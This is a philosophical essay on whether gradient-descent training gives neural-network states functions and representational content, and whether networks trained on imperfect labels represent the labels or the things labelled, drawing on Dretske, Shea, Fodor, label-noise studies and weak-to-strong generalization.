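Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that Dretske's learning step assumes too much. A system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has the right causal and functional organisation, and Wu thinks a theory of how representation begins should explain that organisation. It is hard to see how much of this organisation the step assumes in an animal, but one can write all of it down for a very small network.

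### A network with one weight

Let the label y be +1 for a light surface and −1 for a dark one, and let a hidden unit h also take only the values +1 and −1. The output is w × h, where w is the only weight that training can change. The loss is half the squared error:

loss = ½(wh − y)²

The loss rises with w at the rate (wh − y)h. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, each update is therefore

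new w = w + 0.1 × (y − wh) × h = w + 0.1 × (yh − w)

The second form holds because h² is always 1. The product yh is +1 when the unit matches the label and −1 when it does not.

Suppose w starts at 0 and the unit always agrees with the label. The weight moves to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. After n updates it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 0.9 at the 22nd update and approaches 1, where the output equals the label. If the unit is uncorrelated with the label, the first update is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, so it averages zero, and the weight then drifts around zero.

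A unit that agrees nine times out of ten ends up with a weight of about 0.8. At that value each agreement adds 0.02 and each disagreement subtracts 0.18, so nine agreements balance one disagreement. A unit that always disagrees gets a weight of −1 and is just as useful, but its +1 stands for a dark surface.

This is recruitment in Dretske's sense. The unit controls the output because it was correlated with light surfaces during training, which would have left an uncorrelated unit with almost no influence. If the trained network is shown a grey card in bright light and the unit takes the value +1, the unit has failed to do what explains its control of the output.

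The arithmetic also suggests an answer to Wu. The learning step here needs only a multiplication, a subtraction and a rule for changing w, and none of these already represents a surface. But Wu sets a higher standard than Dretske, requiring that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not merely to an observer. The term (y − wh) arguably meets that requirement during training, because it measures the error and changes the weight, but nothing in this network meets it after training.

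Dretske's indicator exists before learning puts it to use, but in larger networks training usually also changes the weights that lead into a hidden unit. If h = v × x for some input x, the derivative of the loss with respect to v is (wh − y) × w × x. This is zero when w is zero, so training tunes a unit only to the extent that the rest of the network already uses it. The indicator and its use therefore develop together, as they presumably did in the toad.

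### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Teleosemanticists usually trace functions to natural selection or, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "some other similar process". Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and its similarity to natural selection is open to dispute.

Mutations are random, while gradient descent moves each weight in a direction calculated to reduce the training loss. Goldstein and Levinstein, in the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this the crucial disanalogy but do not think it matters to teleosemantics. They argue that in both cases an optimisation process supplies a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That may be enough to give the whole network a function, but it does not by itself give one to any particular hidden state.

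Because the direction of each update is calculated, training can also favour a unit before it has had any effect on the output, which their reply does not address. Natural selection can favour a trait only after the trait has had effects in some ancestor. In the one-weight network, w is 0 at the first update, so the unit has no effect on the output. The training program calculates what a slightly larger weight would have done. The first update is therefore due to the unit's agreement with the label, not to anything the unit contributed to the output. This fits Dretske's view that a state is recruited because of what it indicates. It is harder to reconcile with theories on which a function is a past effect, though these theories can appeal to the unit's effects on the output from the second update onwards.

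Another difference is that toads with the right cells competed with toads that lacked them, whereas training modifies a single network. One reply is that functions need competition but not reproduction. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, holds that an item can owe its function to differential retention, in which some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do. Connections between nerve cells are his main example. The units of a network can compete in a comparable way. Suppose the output is the sum of two weighted units, one that always agrees with the label and one that agrees nine times out of ten. Starting from zero, their weights on average develop like this:

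| Updates | Weight of the unit that always agrees | Weight of the unit that agrees nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

On its own, the less reliable unit would have reached 0.8. Here its weight rises at first because it carries information about the label, then falls almost to zero because the better unit makes it redundant. Training has retained one unit rather than the other. But if the engineer had stopped training after 13 updates, the network would have relied on both, so the functions that training confers can depend on when it ends.

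Training can credit individual units for a low loss, even though each update changes all the weights at once in response to one error. The change in each weight is proportional to that error times the activity of its own unit, so a unit that didn't help gets no systematic increase. Natural selection assigns credit less precisely, since a toad survives or dies with all its traits. Cases in which units share a job are harder. Two identical units that always agree with the label end up with weights of 0.5 each. If one then takes the wrong value, the output is 0, halfway between light and dark. Both units seem to have the same function, as a pair of kidneys does.

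By-products are more troublesome. Suppose an engineer has only 25 photographs and the program goes over them repeatedly. An irrelevant unit might agree with 15 of the 25 labels by coincidence, and its weight would settle near 0.2. Training would retain the unit because it agrees with those labels, although that agreement reflects nothing about surfaces in general. Other hidden states may carry genuine information that the network never uses.

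Researchers look for information in hidden states with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a chosen feature from those states. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes classified squares as black, white or empty from its hidden states with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves. Researchers therefore edited the states that the probes had identified, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. This kind of test can show that a network uses a state, but not how the state came to be used, which is what a historical theory of functions is about.

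A definition of function broad enough to cover training also risks covering too much. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that F is a function of S if F is a consequence of S's being there and S is there because it does F. A recruited hidden unit meets this definition, but so does a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to mend it.

### Shea's task functions

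The hose is one of the cases that led Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, to a narrower account. For Shea the functions that matter belong to outputs of a whole system, and he calls them task functions. An output F is a task function of a system if:

- the system produces F in response to a range of different inputs and under a range of relevant external conditions; and
- either F has a history of systematic stabilisation, or someone designed the system to produce F.

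Stabilisation can come from natural selection, from learning with feedback, or from an output's contribution to the survival of an individual organism. A person who earns points for pressing a key whenever a certain image appears soon develops a stable disposition to do so. The points explain this disposition, whatever part evolution may have played. Shea also counts feedback on near misses, where coming close to F makes the system more likely to achieve F later. Training on squared error works this way, since it can improve a network that never gives exactly the right answer.

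The reflectance network plausibly meets both conditions, if F is producing a number close to the reflectance of the marked patch. A well-trained network has something like lightness constancy, since it gives nearly the same answer for a white sheet in shade and in sunlight. Two almost identical photographs would not count as different inputs, because Shea excludes mere generalisation from one stimulus to its neighbours. Counting gradient descent as learning with feedback is the doubtful step. Shea takes that category from the behavioural sciences without defining it, and feedback there is usually something that happens to the learner. In supervised training, a program computes the feedback from a stored label. But a teacher who marks a pupil's answers from a key does much the same thing, and the pupil clearly learns from feedback.

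To show how internal states acquire contents, Shea describes a simple robot that moves along a line to a charging point. One internal register, r, correlates with the robot's position, and another, t, with the charger's position. The robot subtracts r from t and uses the difference to set its speed, so it stops when the difference is zero. Reaching the charger is a task function because recharging has kept the robot going or has fixed the value of t. The correlations explain how the robot succeeds. If noise disturbs r and the robot stops in the wrong place, the explanation is that r misrepresented the robot's position.

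The registers also correlate with other things, such as the activity of the robot's sensors. If a lamp stands at one end of the line, r correlates with the brightness of the light. Shea sets these correlations aside because they explain the robot's success less directly. Brightness, for example, matters only because it correlates with position. For such a simple robot, he says it is still indeterminate whether t represents the location of a power source or of a place worth reaching.

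This approach extends to the hidden states of the reflectance network, including those that never had labels. Suppose the network estimates the illumination and divides the luminance by it. The grey card sends 27 units of light to the camera under an illumination of 300, so the network should output 27/300, or 0.09. Instead, the hidden state takes the value that normally goes with an illumination of 30, and the network outputs 27/30, or 0.90. On Shea's scheme, the state has misrepresented the illumination, and that explains the wrong answer.

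Shea's account also deals better with by-products than an account that gives each unit a function just because training retained it. It rules out a hidden state that carries unused information, because that state does not help explain the network's success. It rules out the unit that matched 15 of 25 labels by coincidence on different grounds. Shea requires a correlation to hold for a single underlying reason across the cases in which the system relies on it. He imagines someone who falls ill after eating meat of a certain shade of green and then avoids all food of that colour. If leaves of the same shade happen to contain a plant toxin, avoiding them is wise only by accident, because the reason the colour correlates with illness in meat does not apply to leaves.

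On this account, a hidden state can fail to perform its function even if no one can show that training selected that state individually. Training need only have stabilised the output, and the state's correlation with something must explain how the network produces that output. However, the account depends on there being a correct description of how the network works, and this is often unknown for large networks.

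### Designers and users

Networks differ from animals in that people make them for a purpose. Shea allows for this by counting design as a source of task functions, and he adds that a database can represent whatever its programmer intends. He then sets design aside because he wants to explain content without presupposing a designer's thoughts. Someone who only wants to know what a network's states represent doesn't have that reason to ignore its makers.

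*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that philosophers took etiological functions from biology and that using them for AI "has not been sufficiently justified". (Metasemantics is the study of what gives representations their content.) The abstract proposes deployment functions instead. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text.

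Engineers rarely know what the parts of a trained network do, and Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque network therefore lack functions derived from intentions. The reply in the conference abstract uses the example of Roman marine concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about the plates, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. The minerals help it do so by forming plates, so on this view forming plates is their function. Similarly, a hidden state can have the function of carrying information about illumination if that is how it helps the network do what people use it for.

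The two kinds of function can yield different errors. Suppose a museum uses the reflectance network to find sheets of paper that have yellowed with age, since yellowed paper reflects less light. The museum photographs a new sheet of grey paper, and a hidden unit takes the value that goes with low reflectance. The unit is right by the standard of its training but may be wrong by the standard of the museum's purpose, because the sheet has not aged. But one could also say that the unit serves the museum by carrying information about reflectance, and that the mistake is to treat low reflectance as a sign of age. The deployment account needs a rule for choosing between these descriptions. Under Shea's preference for the most direct explanation of success, the unit would represent yellowing.

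According to the conference abstract, deployment functions suit interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks to predict failures and improve performance on current tasks. Those aims mostly concern present use. It is still hard to explain why a network fails without its training history. For example, an engineer will want to know if the museum's lamps are bluer than any in the training photographs. But this history explains the error at the museum and doesn't supply the standard that makes it an error, so using history this way is compatible with deployment functions.

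We may not need to choose a single standard. Shea mentions that someone could use a glow worm as a switch to turn on the heating after dark. The worm would then have a task function from its user as well as those from its evolution, and the two might conflict. Similarly, a network could have some functions from training and others from deployment. The drawback of deployment functions is that they make content depend on people's purposes, so a hidden state's correctness condition could change when a new customer downloads the network. Training objectives and labels would then matter only insofar as they help produce a network that people can use.

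The dispute is at an early stage. *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, the Pioneer Centre for AI's description of a Danish research programme, lists how a component's function relates to the training objective among its open questions. For a workshop in November 2026, the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence in Copenhagen has invited papers on whether AI models undergo selection "in the proper sense".

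### Present causal role, and words with a history

Robert Cummins defines functions without reference to history or purposes. On his theory, a component's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that a scientist wants to explain. A hidden unit's function would then be its current causal role, which interventions like those on Othello-GPT can reveal.

This theory lacks a standard that a component can fail to meet. If a fault reverses the sign of a weight, the unit behind it simply has a different causal role, and the network has different capacities. An engineer can call the old role correct, but that reintroduces a purpose or a history. Shea adds that any capacity can be analysed this way, including the capacity to give wrong answers about grey cards. His own account keeps Cummins's kind of explanation for the internal states and uses stabilisation to pick out the capacity.

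A forward-looking account of functions could supply the missing standard by counting as functions those effects that further training would reinforce. Shea objects to such accounts because too many effects would be stabilised in some circumstances or other, and because an effect that has not yet happened cannot help explain why the system behaves as it does now. A network with fixed weights poses another problem, because it will not be trained further. Buckner nevertheless defends a forward-looking theory of content, which is mainly relevant to how a system can correct its errors.

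Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start instead from externalism, the view that facts outside a system help determine what its states and outputs mean. One example is Saul Kripke's account of names, on which people today can refer to Aristotle because a chain of speakers links their use of the name to him. Cappelen and Dever imagine a program, SmartCredit, that classifies some loan applicants as "high risk". They argue that this output can mean high risk because of its causal history. They also think that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and that philosophers should abstract from the human details before applying the theories to machines.

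This works best for outputs that use a public vocabulary. An engineer who attaches the label "high risk" to records of defaulted loans connects the output with a phrase that already has a meaning. A hidden unit has no such phrase. An externalist could still say that the unit's causal history links it to some property, but would then have to explain which of the many properties in that history the unit represents, and functions were supposed to provide that explanation.

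### Swampman, chance weights and copies

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing a perfect physical duplicate of him. Swampman walks and talks like Davidson but has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. If functions depend on history, none of his brain states has a function, and on the usual teleosemantic theories none of them represents anything. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* (2023) reports that critics regard this dependence on history as the central weakness of such theories.

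Shea accepts that a creature formed by chance would at first have no task functions or states with content, but he tries to make this less strange. He imagines lightning producing two macaques, one that reaches for grapes and one that always reaches 15 degrees to their right. At first, he argues, nothing makes either monkey correct or incorrect. After they have lived for a while, getting grapes has helped keep the first monkey alive and has reinforced its way of reaching, while reaching to the right has done neither for the second. The first monkey now has task functions and states with content, although it has no ancestors.

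The equivalent for a network would be a file that a faulty disk fills with random numbers that happen to match the weights of the trained reflectance network exactly. Both networks output 0.90 when shown the grey card in bright light. If Shea is right about the monkeys, only the trained network has made a mistake about the card. The accidental network also has fewer ways than the monkey to acquire functions later. Its weights stay fixed in use, so it does not learn, and Shea counts contributions to survival only for organisms. It could acquire a design-like function if people found the file and started using it. If engineers tested thousands of random files and kept this one because its answers were accurate, that would be a form of selection, though of the whole file and not of any single unit.

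Chance can also enter at the start of ordinary training. Suppose the weight in the one-weight network happens to begin at exactly 1, so the unit always agrees with the label. The error is then zero at every step, and training never changes the weight. It would be odd to conclude that this unit has no function while an otherwise identical unit that began at 0 has one. A theory of retention can avoid this conclusion, because the weight is still 1 at the end of training only because the unit agreed with the labels. If it had disagreed, training would have changed the weight. The accidental file never went through any such process.

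Companies commonly train a network once and then run many copies of its weight file, none of which has been trained itself. If a system could get functions only from its own learning, the copies could not misrepresent anything, even though the original could. But an individual toad was not selected for its T5.2 cells either. It inherited them from toads that were, and etiological theories count the inherited cells as having the same function. A copied weight likewise has its value because of how the original was trained. Shea allows for a similar case in people, who sometimes pick up a behaviour by imitation, without feedback of their own. The history that stabilised the behaviour may then be that of their social group.

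Copies can also malfunction. If a transmission error turns a weight of 1 into −1, the unit still indicates light surfaces, but the copy now classifies them as dark. The original's history gives us a reason to call this a fault. If engineers train a copy further for a new task, its older functions may lapse, and it will not always be clear when.

A server could hold both a copy of the trained weights and the bit-for-bit identical file that the faulty disk produced. The researchers could not use any probe or intervention to determine which file had states that could be wrong about the card, and on a strictly historical theory they would have to check the records of how each file was produced. On the deployment account the records would not matter, because anyone who used either file to estimate reflectance would have the same reason to call its answer of 0.90 a mistake.

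## Is a network trained on labels about the labels or the things labelled?

Suppose training does give the reflectance network's outputs and hidden states functions. The outputs' function could be to match the labels or to match the surfaces. If every label is true, the training history is the same either way, and the difference matters only when a label is wrong. Philosophers debated a version of this question in the 1980s, with a child and a teacher instead of a network and a dataset.

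### Dretske's learning period

Seven years before *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske proposed in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a state gets its content during a period of learning. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised the argument, which starts from a strict notion of information. A signal r carries the information that a thing s is F, for a receiver with background knowledge k, only if

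p(s is F | r, k) = 1

and the probability given k alone is lower. Information in this sense cannot be false, but a belief can be. The content of a belief therefore has to come from something other than the information it carries at the time.

On one account, a state gets its correctness conditions from teaching. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and gives feedback until the child's brain develops a structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child has a false belief, because the aeroplane has activated a structure that developed to carry information about birds.

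Dretske also asked why a child taught the concept of water does not learn the concept of oxygen instead, since everything the teacher calls water contains oxygen atoms. He suggested testing the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. A child who does not call them water has become sensitive to something other than oxygen. So the content of the child's concept depends partly on how the child would respond to samples not used in the lessons.

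In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) called the proposal "ingenious but hopeless". One of his objections is that the end of the learning period is arbitrary. There is no moment when a child stops learning to use a symbol and starts using it in earnest, yet the proposal makes the difference between truth and falsity depend on such a moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* considers this a relatively technical difficulty.

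Fodor thought a different objection was more serious, one about cases that did not arise during learning. Suppose the child learned without a mistake, and an aeroplane later produces the "bird" state. An aeroplane flying over during the lessons would presumably have produced the same state. For Dretske, information depends on lawful connections, which cover what would have happened as well as what did. The disjunction problem therefore returns, because the lessons connected the state with birds or aeroplanes, which makes the child right to say "bird" at an aeroplane.

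One could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child. Fodor rejected this because it makes the content depend on the teacher's intentions, while Dretske's theory bases content on how the state correlates with the world. The reply also uses one person's thoughts to explain another's, so it cannot explain how thoughts get content in the first place.

### What a training record settles

A network's training run has a last update, which its developers can record, so the end of learning is not vague in the way Fodor complained about. The boundary can still be arbitrary, because which units a network relies on can depend on when training stops.

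But a network may not need a point in time at which learning ends. Dretske needed the learning period to separate the encounters that set a state's content from those in which the state could be wrong. A fixed dataset helps separate them without a cutoff date, because it lists every photograph and label that shaped the weights. An output can also be wrong during training, since there is a label to compare it with.

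Fodor's point about untried cases is harder to answer. A network might learn to classify photographs as huskies or wolves from a dataset with no wolf-coloured huskies. After training, someone shows it such a husky and it outputs "wolf". If the developers saved copies of the network during training, they can show those copies the same photograph. If the late copies also output "wolf", the developers have confirmed what Fodor could only assume about the child, that the new case would have produced the same state during the lessons.

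The reply about correction works better for the network than for the child, because the training program corrects the network by a fixed formula, whatever anyone intended. If the photograph had been in the dataset with the label "husky", the program would have pushed the output towards "husky". But which label the photograph would have had depends on how the labels were produced. If a device that measures a surface produced them, the reading would have depended on physics. A person would have written down what the animal looked like to them, which might have been "wolf". The reply therefore extends the standard to untried cases, but only by appealing to the label each case would have received.

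### One husky in five

Now let the labels be imperfect in the simplest way. Every photograph of a wolf has the label "wolf", but so does one in five photographs of huskies, chosen at random. The network outputs q, its probability for "husky", and training uses cross-entropy, under which the best output is the probability of each label given the photograph. For a photograph that clearly shows a husky,

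expected loss = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest at q = 0.8, where it is 0.500. At an output of 0.99 it is 0.929, so training would push the output down, even though the animal is certainly a husky. An output of 0.8 is exactly right as the probability that the label is "husky", but too low as the probability that the animal is a husky.

It may seem to follow that training has made the output about the label. But random errors of this kind can be undone. For any photograph x,

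p(label "husky" | x) = 0.8 × p(husky | x)

so dividing the ideal output by 0.8 gives the probability that the animal is a husky. A blurred photograph with a 75 per cent chance of showing a husky gets an output of 0.6. One could therefore read the output as a statement about the animal on a scale that runs from 0 to 0.8, much as 44 and 0.44 could express the same reflectance. The difficulty is that people usually read such outputs at face value. If the chance of a husky is 60 per cent, the output is 0.48, and a program that reports the more probable answer will report a wolf.

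Systematic errors cannot be undone by rescaling. If the annotators call every husky on snow a wolf, the ideal output for a husky on snow is 0, the same as for a wolf on snow. No calculation on the output will then recover which animal was there, even if the photograph makes it obvious. (This differs from a network that relies on snow although its labels are right.)

Theories of content disagree about such a network. On Neander's theory, a state represents what it has the function of responding to, and the network never responds to a photograph's label. The label is in a separate file and affects only later weight updates, whereas the animal affects the state through the light that reached the camera. Neander's reason for excluding "toad food" therefore applies to labels too.

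Millikan's theory seems to imply that the network is about the labels. During training, an output of "husky" lowered the loss only when the label was "husky", whatever the animal was. Shea's preference for the most direct explanation of success seems to have the same result. The animal's breed affects the loss only because it correlates with the label, just as brightness mattered to the success of Shea's robot only because it correlated with position. Both philosophers could also count a wider history, in which people kept the network because it was useful for telling huskies from wolves, but then the content would no longer come from the training objective and the labels alone.

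### Labels with nothing behind them

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues removed the connection between labels and things by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. They trained several kinds of network on the true labels and on the random ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the labels, on the training photographs and on new ones, for networks trained without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

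| Network | True labels: training | True labels: new photographs | Random labels: training | Random labels: new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With ten classes, guessing is right about 10 per cent of the time. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network matched 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels. Fitting random labels took only a little longer than fitting true ones.

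Suppose a network is trained on photographs with random labels, and it outputs "ship" for a photograph of a frog that was labelled "ship". The output matches the label, but it is hard to say what else it could be right about, because the photographs labelled "ship" have nothing in common except that label. A new photograph has no label to match, since the random draw never covered it. The loss function, the network and the training program were the same as in the runs with true labels. Whatever makes an ordinary image classifier's outputs about frogs must therefore include a connection between frogs and the labels, which neither the loss function nor a perfect score on the training data guarantees.

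The result has held up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a strong refutation of the hope that natural photographs and ordinary training would stop networks from fitting random labels. According to the paper, the experiments show that a network's design alone does not explain why it generalises, so an explanation also has to mention such things as the structure of the data. The paper cautions that they do not show that networks cannot generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats it as still an open question how a perfect fit to the training data can be harmless when the labels are true.

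Networks can still learn something when trained on random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new photographs with real ones. The earlier training sometimes helped with the later task and sometimes hurt it, because later layers had become too specialised. So the hidden states may have picked up regularities in the first set of photographs. But any content they have as a result comes from those photographs, since the random labels contained no information about them.

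When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted every training label, and their errors on new photographs rose steadily with the proportion of random labels. This complicates the husky example, where the figure of 0.8 was based on an unlimited supply of photographs. A large network trained repeatedly on a finite set can learn each label separately. It may then give a mislabelled husky an output near 0 and the other huskies outputs near 1. The output for the mislabelled husky matches its label but not the animal, though the network may still be right about the animal in most new photographs.

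### Errors in standard test sets

Labels in ordinary datasets fall between perfect and random. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged examples where a trained network's predictions suggested that the label was wrong. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest sets, and chose between the original label, the network's suggestion, both and neither. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it. On average the workers confirmed 51 per cent of the flagged cases, which implies an error rate of at least 3.3 per cent across the ten sets. It ranged from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick drawings.

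The workers confirmed 2,916 errors in 50,000 ImageNet images, or about 6 per cent. Experts then examined a smaller sample for about 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' 5 seconds, and found problems with 16 per cent of the images that the program had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true rate is closer to 20 per cent. However, in more than half of the problem cases among those unflagged images, both labels applied, so the original label was not false, just as "sledge" is not false of a photograph of a husky pulling a sledge. The experts replaced the original label with the suggested one in only 3.2 per cent of the unflagged images.

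The audit also compared 34 trained networks on the ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. Networks that scored highest against the original, wrong labels tended to score lowest against the corrected ones. NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. None of these images had been in the training data, so NASNet had not memorised their labels. It appears to have learned patterns in annotators' mistakes and applied them to new photographs. Compared with most of the other networks, its outputs on those images were more often right about the label annotators had given and more often wrong about what the photograph showed.

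Some of this reversal may come from how the researchers chose the images. They flagged ImageNet images using a ResNet-50 and kept those for which people preferred its suggestion to the original label. That favours networks similar to ResNet-50, which itself rose to second place. An answer that matches the wrong label cannot match the corrected one, so a high score on the original labels limits the possible score on the corrected labels. Over the whole test set, removing the errors barely changed the ranking. Northcutt and colleagues leave open whether the larger networks had fitted errors in the training labels or had designs tuned to the flawed test set.

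Auditing labels in this way means assuming that a label can be wrong, and therefore that something other than the label determines what the image shows. But the auditors could correct the old labels only with new ones, and even the experts initially disagreed about 23 per cent of the images.

### Students more accurate than their supervisors

If a network trained on imperfect labels could only be about the labels, its departures from them would simply be errors. In some experiments the departures are improvements. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong language models on answers from weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They first trained a small model on true labels and used its answers to new questions as labels for a larger "student". Then they trained the same large model on true labels,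 to see how well it could do. They measured the student's improvement as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a percentage of correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent, the student 75 and the model trained on true labels 90, the student has recovered half the gap. This measure has since entered textbooks, among them *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

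Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but over 40 per cent when student and supervisor were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. The strongest students were from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have since overtaken, so these figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size today.

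A natural explanation is that the large model had already learned to distinguish true answers from false ones during its earlier training on text. The weak labels then only indicated which of the distinctions it could already draw was relevant. Similarly, a person can teach the word "husky" despite pointing at a few wrong dogs, if the learner can already tell the breeds apart. On this explanation, the labels are evidence of what the task is, and a sufficiently good learner can discount some of their errors.

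However, the objective still favoured imitation. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, errors included, and recover none of the gap. The husky calculation suggests the same. They saw signs of this copying within a single pass through the data. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the true labels.

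Fodor's complaint about the learning period therefore has some force for networks after all. Training has an exact, recorded end, but whether a student network's answers follow the truth or the supervisor can depend on when training happened to stop.

A different loss gave the best results on the language tasks. It also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. In a few cases, the student's answers then matched the truth more often than they matched the labels it was trained on. It would be odd to say that such a student's answers are about what its supervisor would have said. But this loss rewarded more than agreement with the labels, so the result does not show that labels alone can direct a network to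 the truth.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, related the improvement to the student's failure to fit its labels. For squared error, and under idealised assumptions about which functions the student can learn, they showed that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − student's misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. One of the assumptions is that the student can learn the true function. It improves because it cannot also reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes. If the student's outputs are about the labels, the misfit of 0.04 measures how wrong they are. If they are about the world, the same 0.04 is a lower bound on how far the student has improved on its supervisor.

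### Labels from a simulator

Corney and Lotto, in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?* (2007), avoided imperfect labels by training small networks on synthetic scenes. A program generated scenes of overlapping surfaces under uneven light, and the networks learned to estimate the reflectance of a surface from the resulting image. The label was the reflectance the program had used to draw the surface, so it could not be wrong about the scene.

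The networks became accurate at this task even though the images, like all images of lit surfaces, were ambiguous. They also made some of the mistakes that people make, such as judging the same grey to be lighter on a dark background than on a light one. Only networks trained on scenes with depth reproduced White's illusion, in which identical grey patches look lighter when they interrupt black stripes than when they interrupt white ones. Corney and Lotto concluded that such illusions come from learning how images relate to scenes, and that any visual system facing the same ambiguity should be subject to them.

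This is the clearest case so far in which a trained network seems to be wrong about a surface. In the illusions, two patches have the same reflectance, but the network gives them different values, and it didn't learn to do so from an annotator's mistake. One could still read each output as an average over the surfaces that produced similar images in training, but the objection to reading the output of 0.44 that way applies here too.

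A sceptic could object that the networks never encountered surfaces, only numbers in a program that stood in for them. Given a photograph of the grey card, such a network might produce an output about the card's reflectance or about the value the program would have used to draw it. The two readings rarely differ in practice, because the program uses the same relation between light, illumination and reflectance that holds for real paper. They would differ if the simulation got the physics wrong, for instance by leaving out glossy surfaces. On Burge's theory, the simulated scenes would then be the network's home environment, and a real glossy card would be as foreign to it as our puddles were to Twin Fred.

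### Evidence or definition

A label can come from a person, an instrument or a simulator, and the source affects what training can make an output about. Most annotators of photographs see only the photograph, so an animal in it affects the label only through the picture, unless the annotator knows something more about the animal. An instrument usually measures the thing itself, so a device held against a photographed card gives the same reading whatever the photograph looks like.

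The source of the labels changes the best output for the ambiguous patch of paper, which was a white sheet (reflectance 0.90) three times in four and otherwise a grey card (0.09). Suppose that annotators who see only the patch always judge it to be white. Under squared error, the best output for a network trained on their labels is 0.90. If the labels come from an instrument, or from a simulator that draws white sheets and grey cards in the same three-to-one proportion, the best output is about 0.70. With the instrument's labels, the best output depends on how often such patches are really grey. The annotators would give the same labels even if every such patch were a grey card, so the network trained on those labels would be the same too.

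Instruments still leave some ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the height of a mercury column depends on air pressure as well as temperature, and that people could use the same column to measure either. A network trained on its readings would have the same ambiguity. To resolve it, someone has to say what the instrument is for, or show that only temperature varied enough in the training data to explain the network's success.

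Labels can be viewed as evidence of a property that things have anyway, or as defining the category, so that "wolf" in the network's output means only "the kind of picture that gets the label 'wolf'". The second view is sometimes right. Northcutt and colleagues note that ImageNet has two separate classes called "maillot", a type of swimsuit. If nothing about the swimsuits distinguishes the two classes, an output that picks one over the other can only be right or wrong about the labelling. The same may be true of categories such as "offensive", where some people would say there is no fact beyond people's judgements.

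The definitional view has trouble explaining why anyone would correct the label on a photograph of a husky or a wolf. If a photograph labelled "wolf" showed a wolf by definition, an audit could only replace one definition with another. But this argument is about what people mean by their labels. The training program handles true and false labels in the same way, and would fit the corrected file just as well as the original. A defender of the evidential view therefore has to explain why the standard people use for the labels also applies to the network.

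When labels are measured or simulated, the training history provides much of the reason to think the network is about the surfaces rather than the labels. The labels depended on the surfaces, and that dependence explains why the network is accurate about new surfaces. This reason is weaker where human annotators make systematic mistakes, because what they would say then explains the network's success better than the facts about the surfaces do. One can still appeal to what the annotators were trying to report, since Fodor's reason for ruling out a teacher's intentions applies only to a theory of how thought gets its content.

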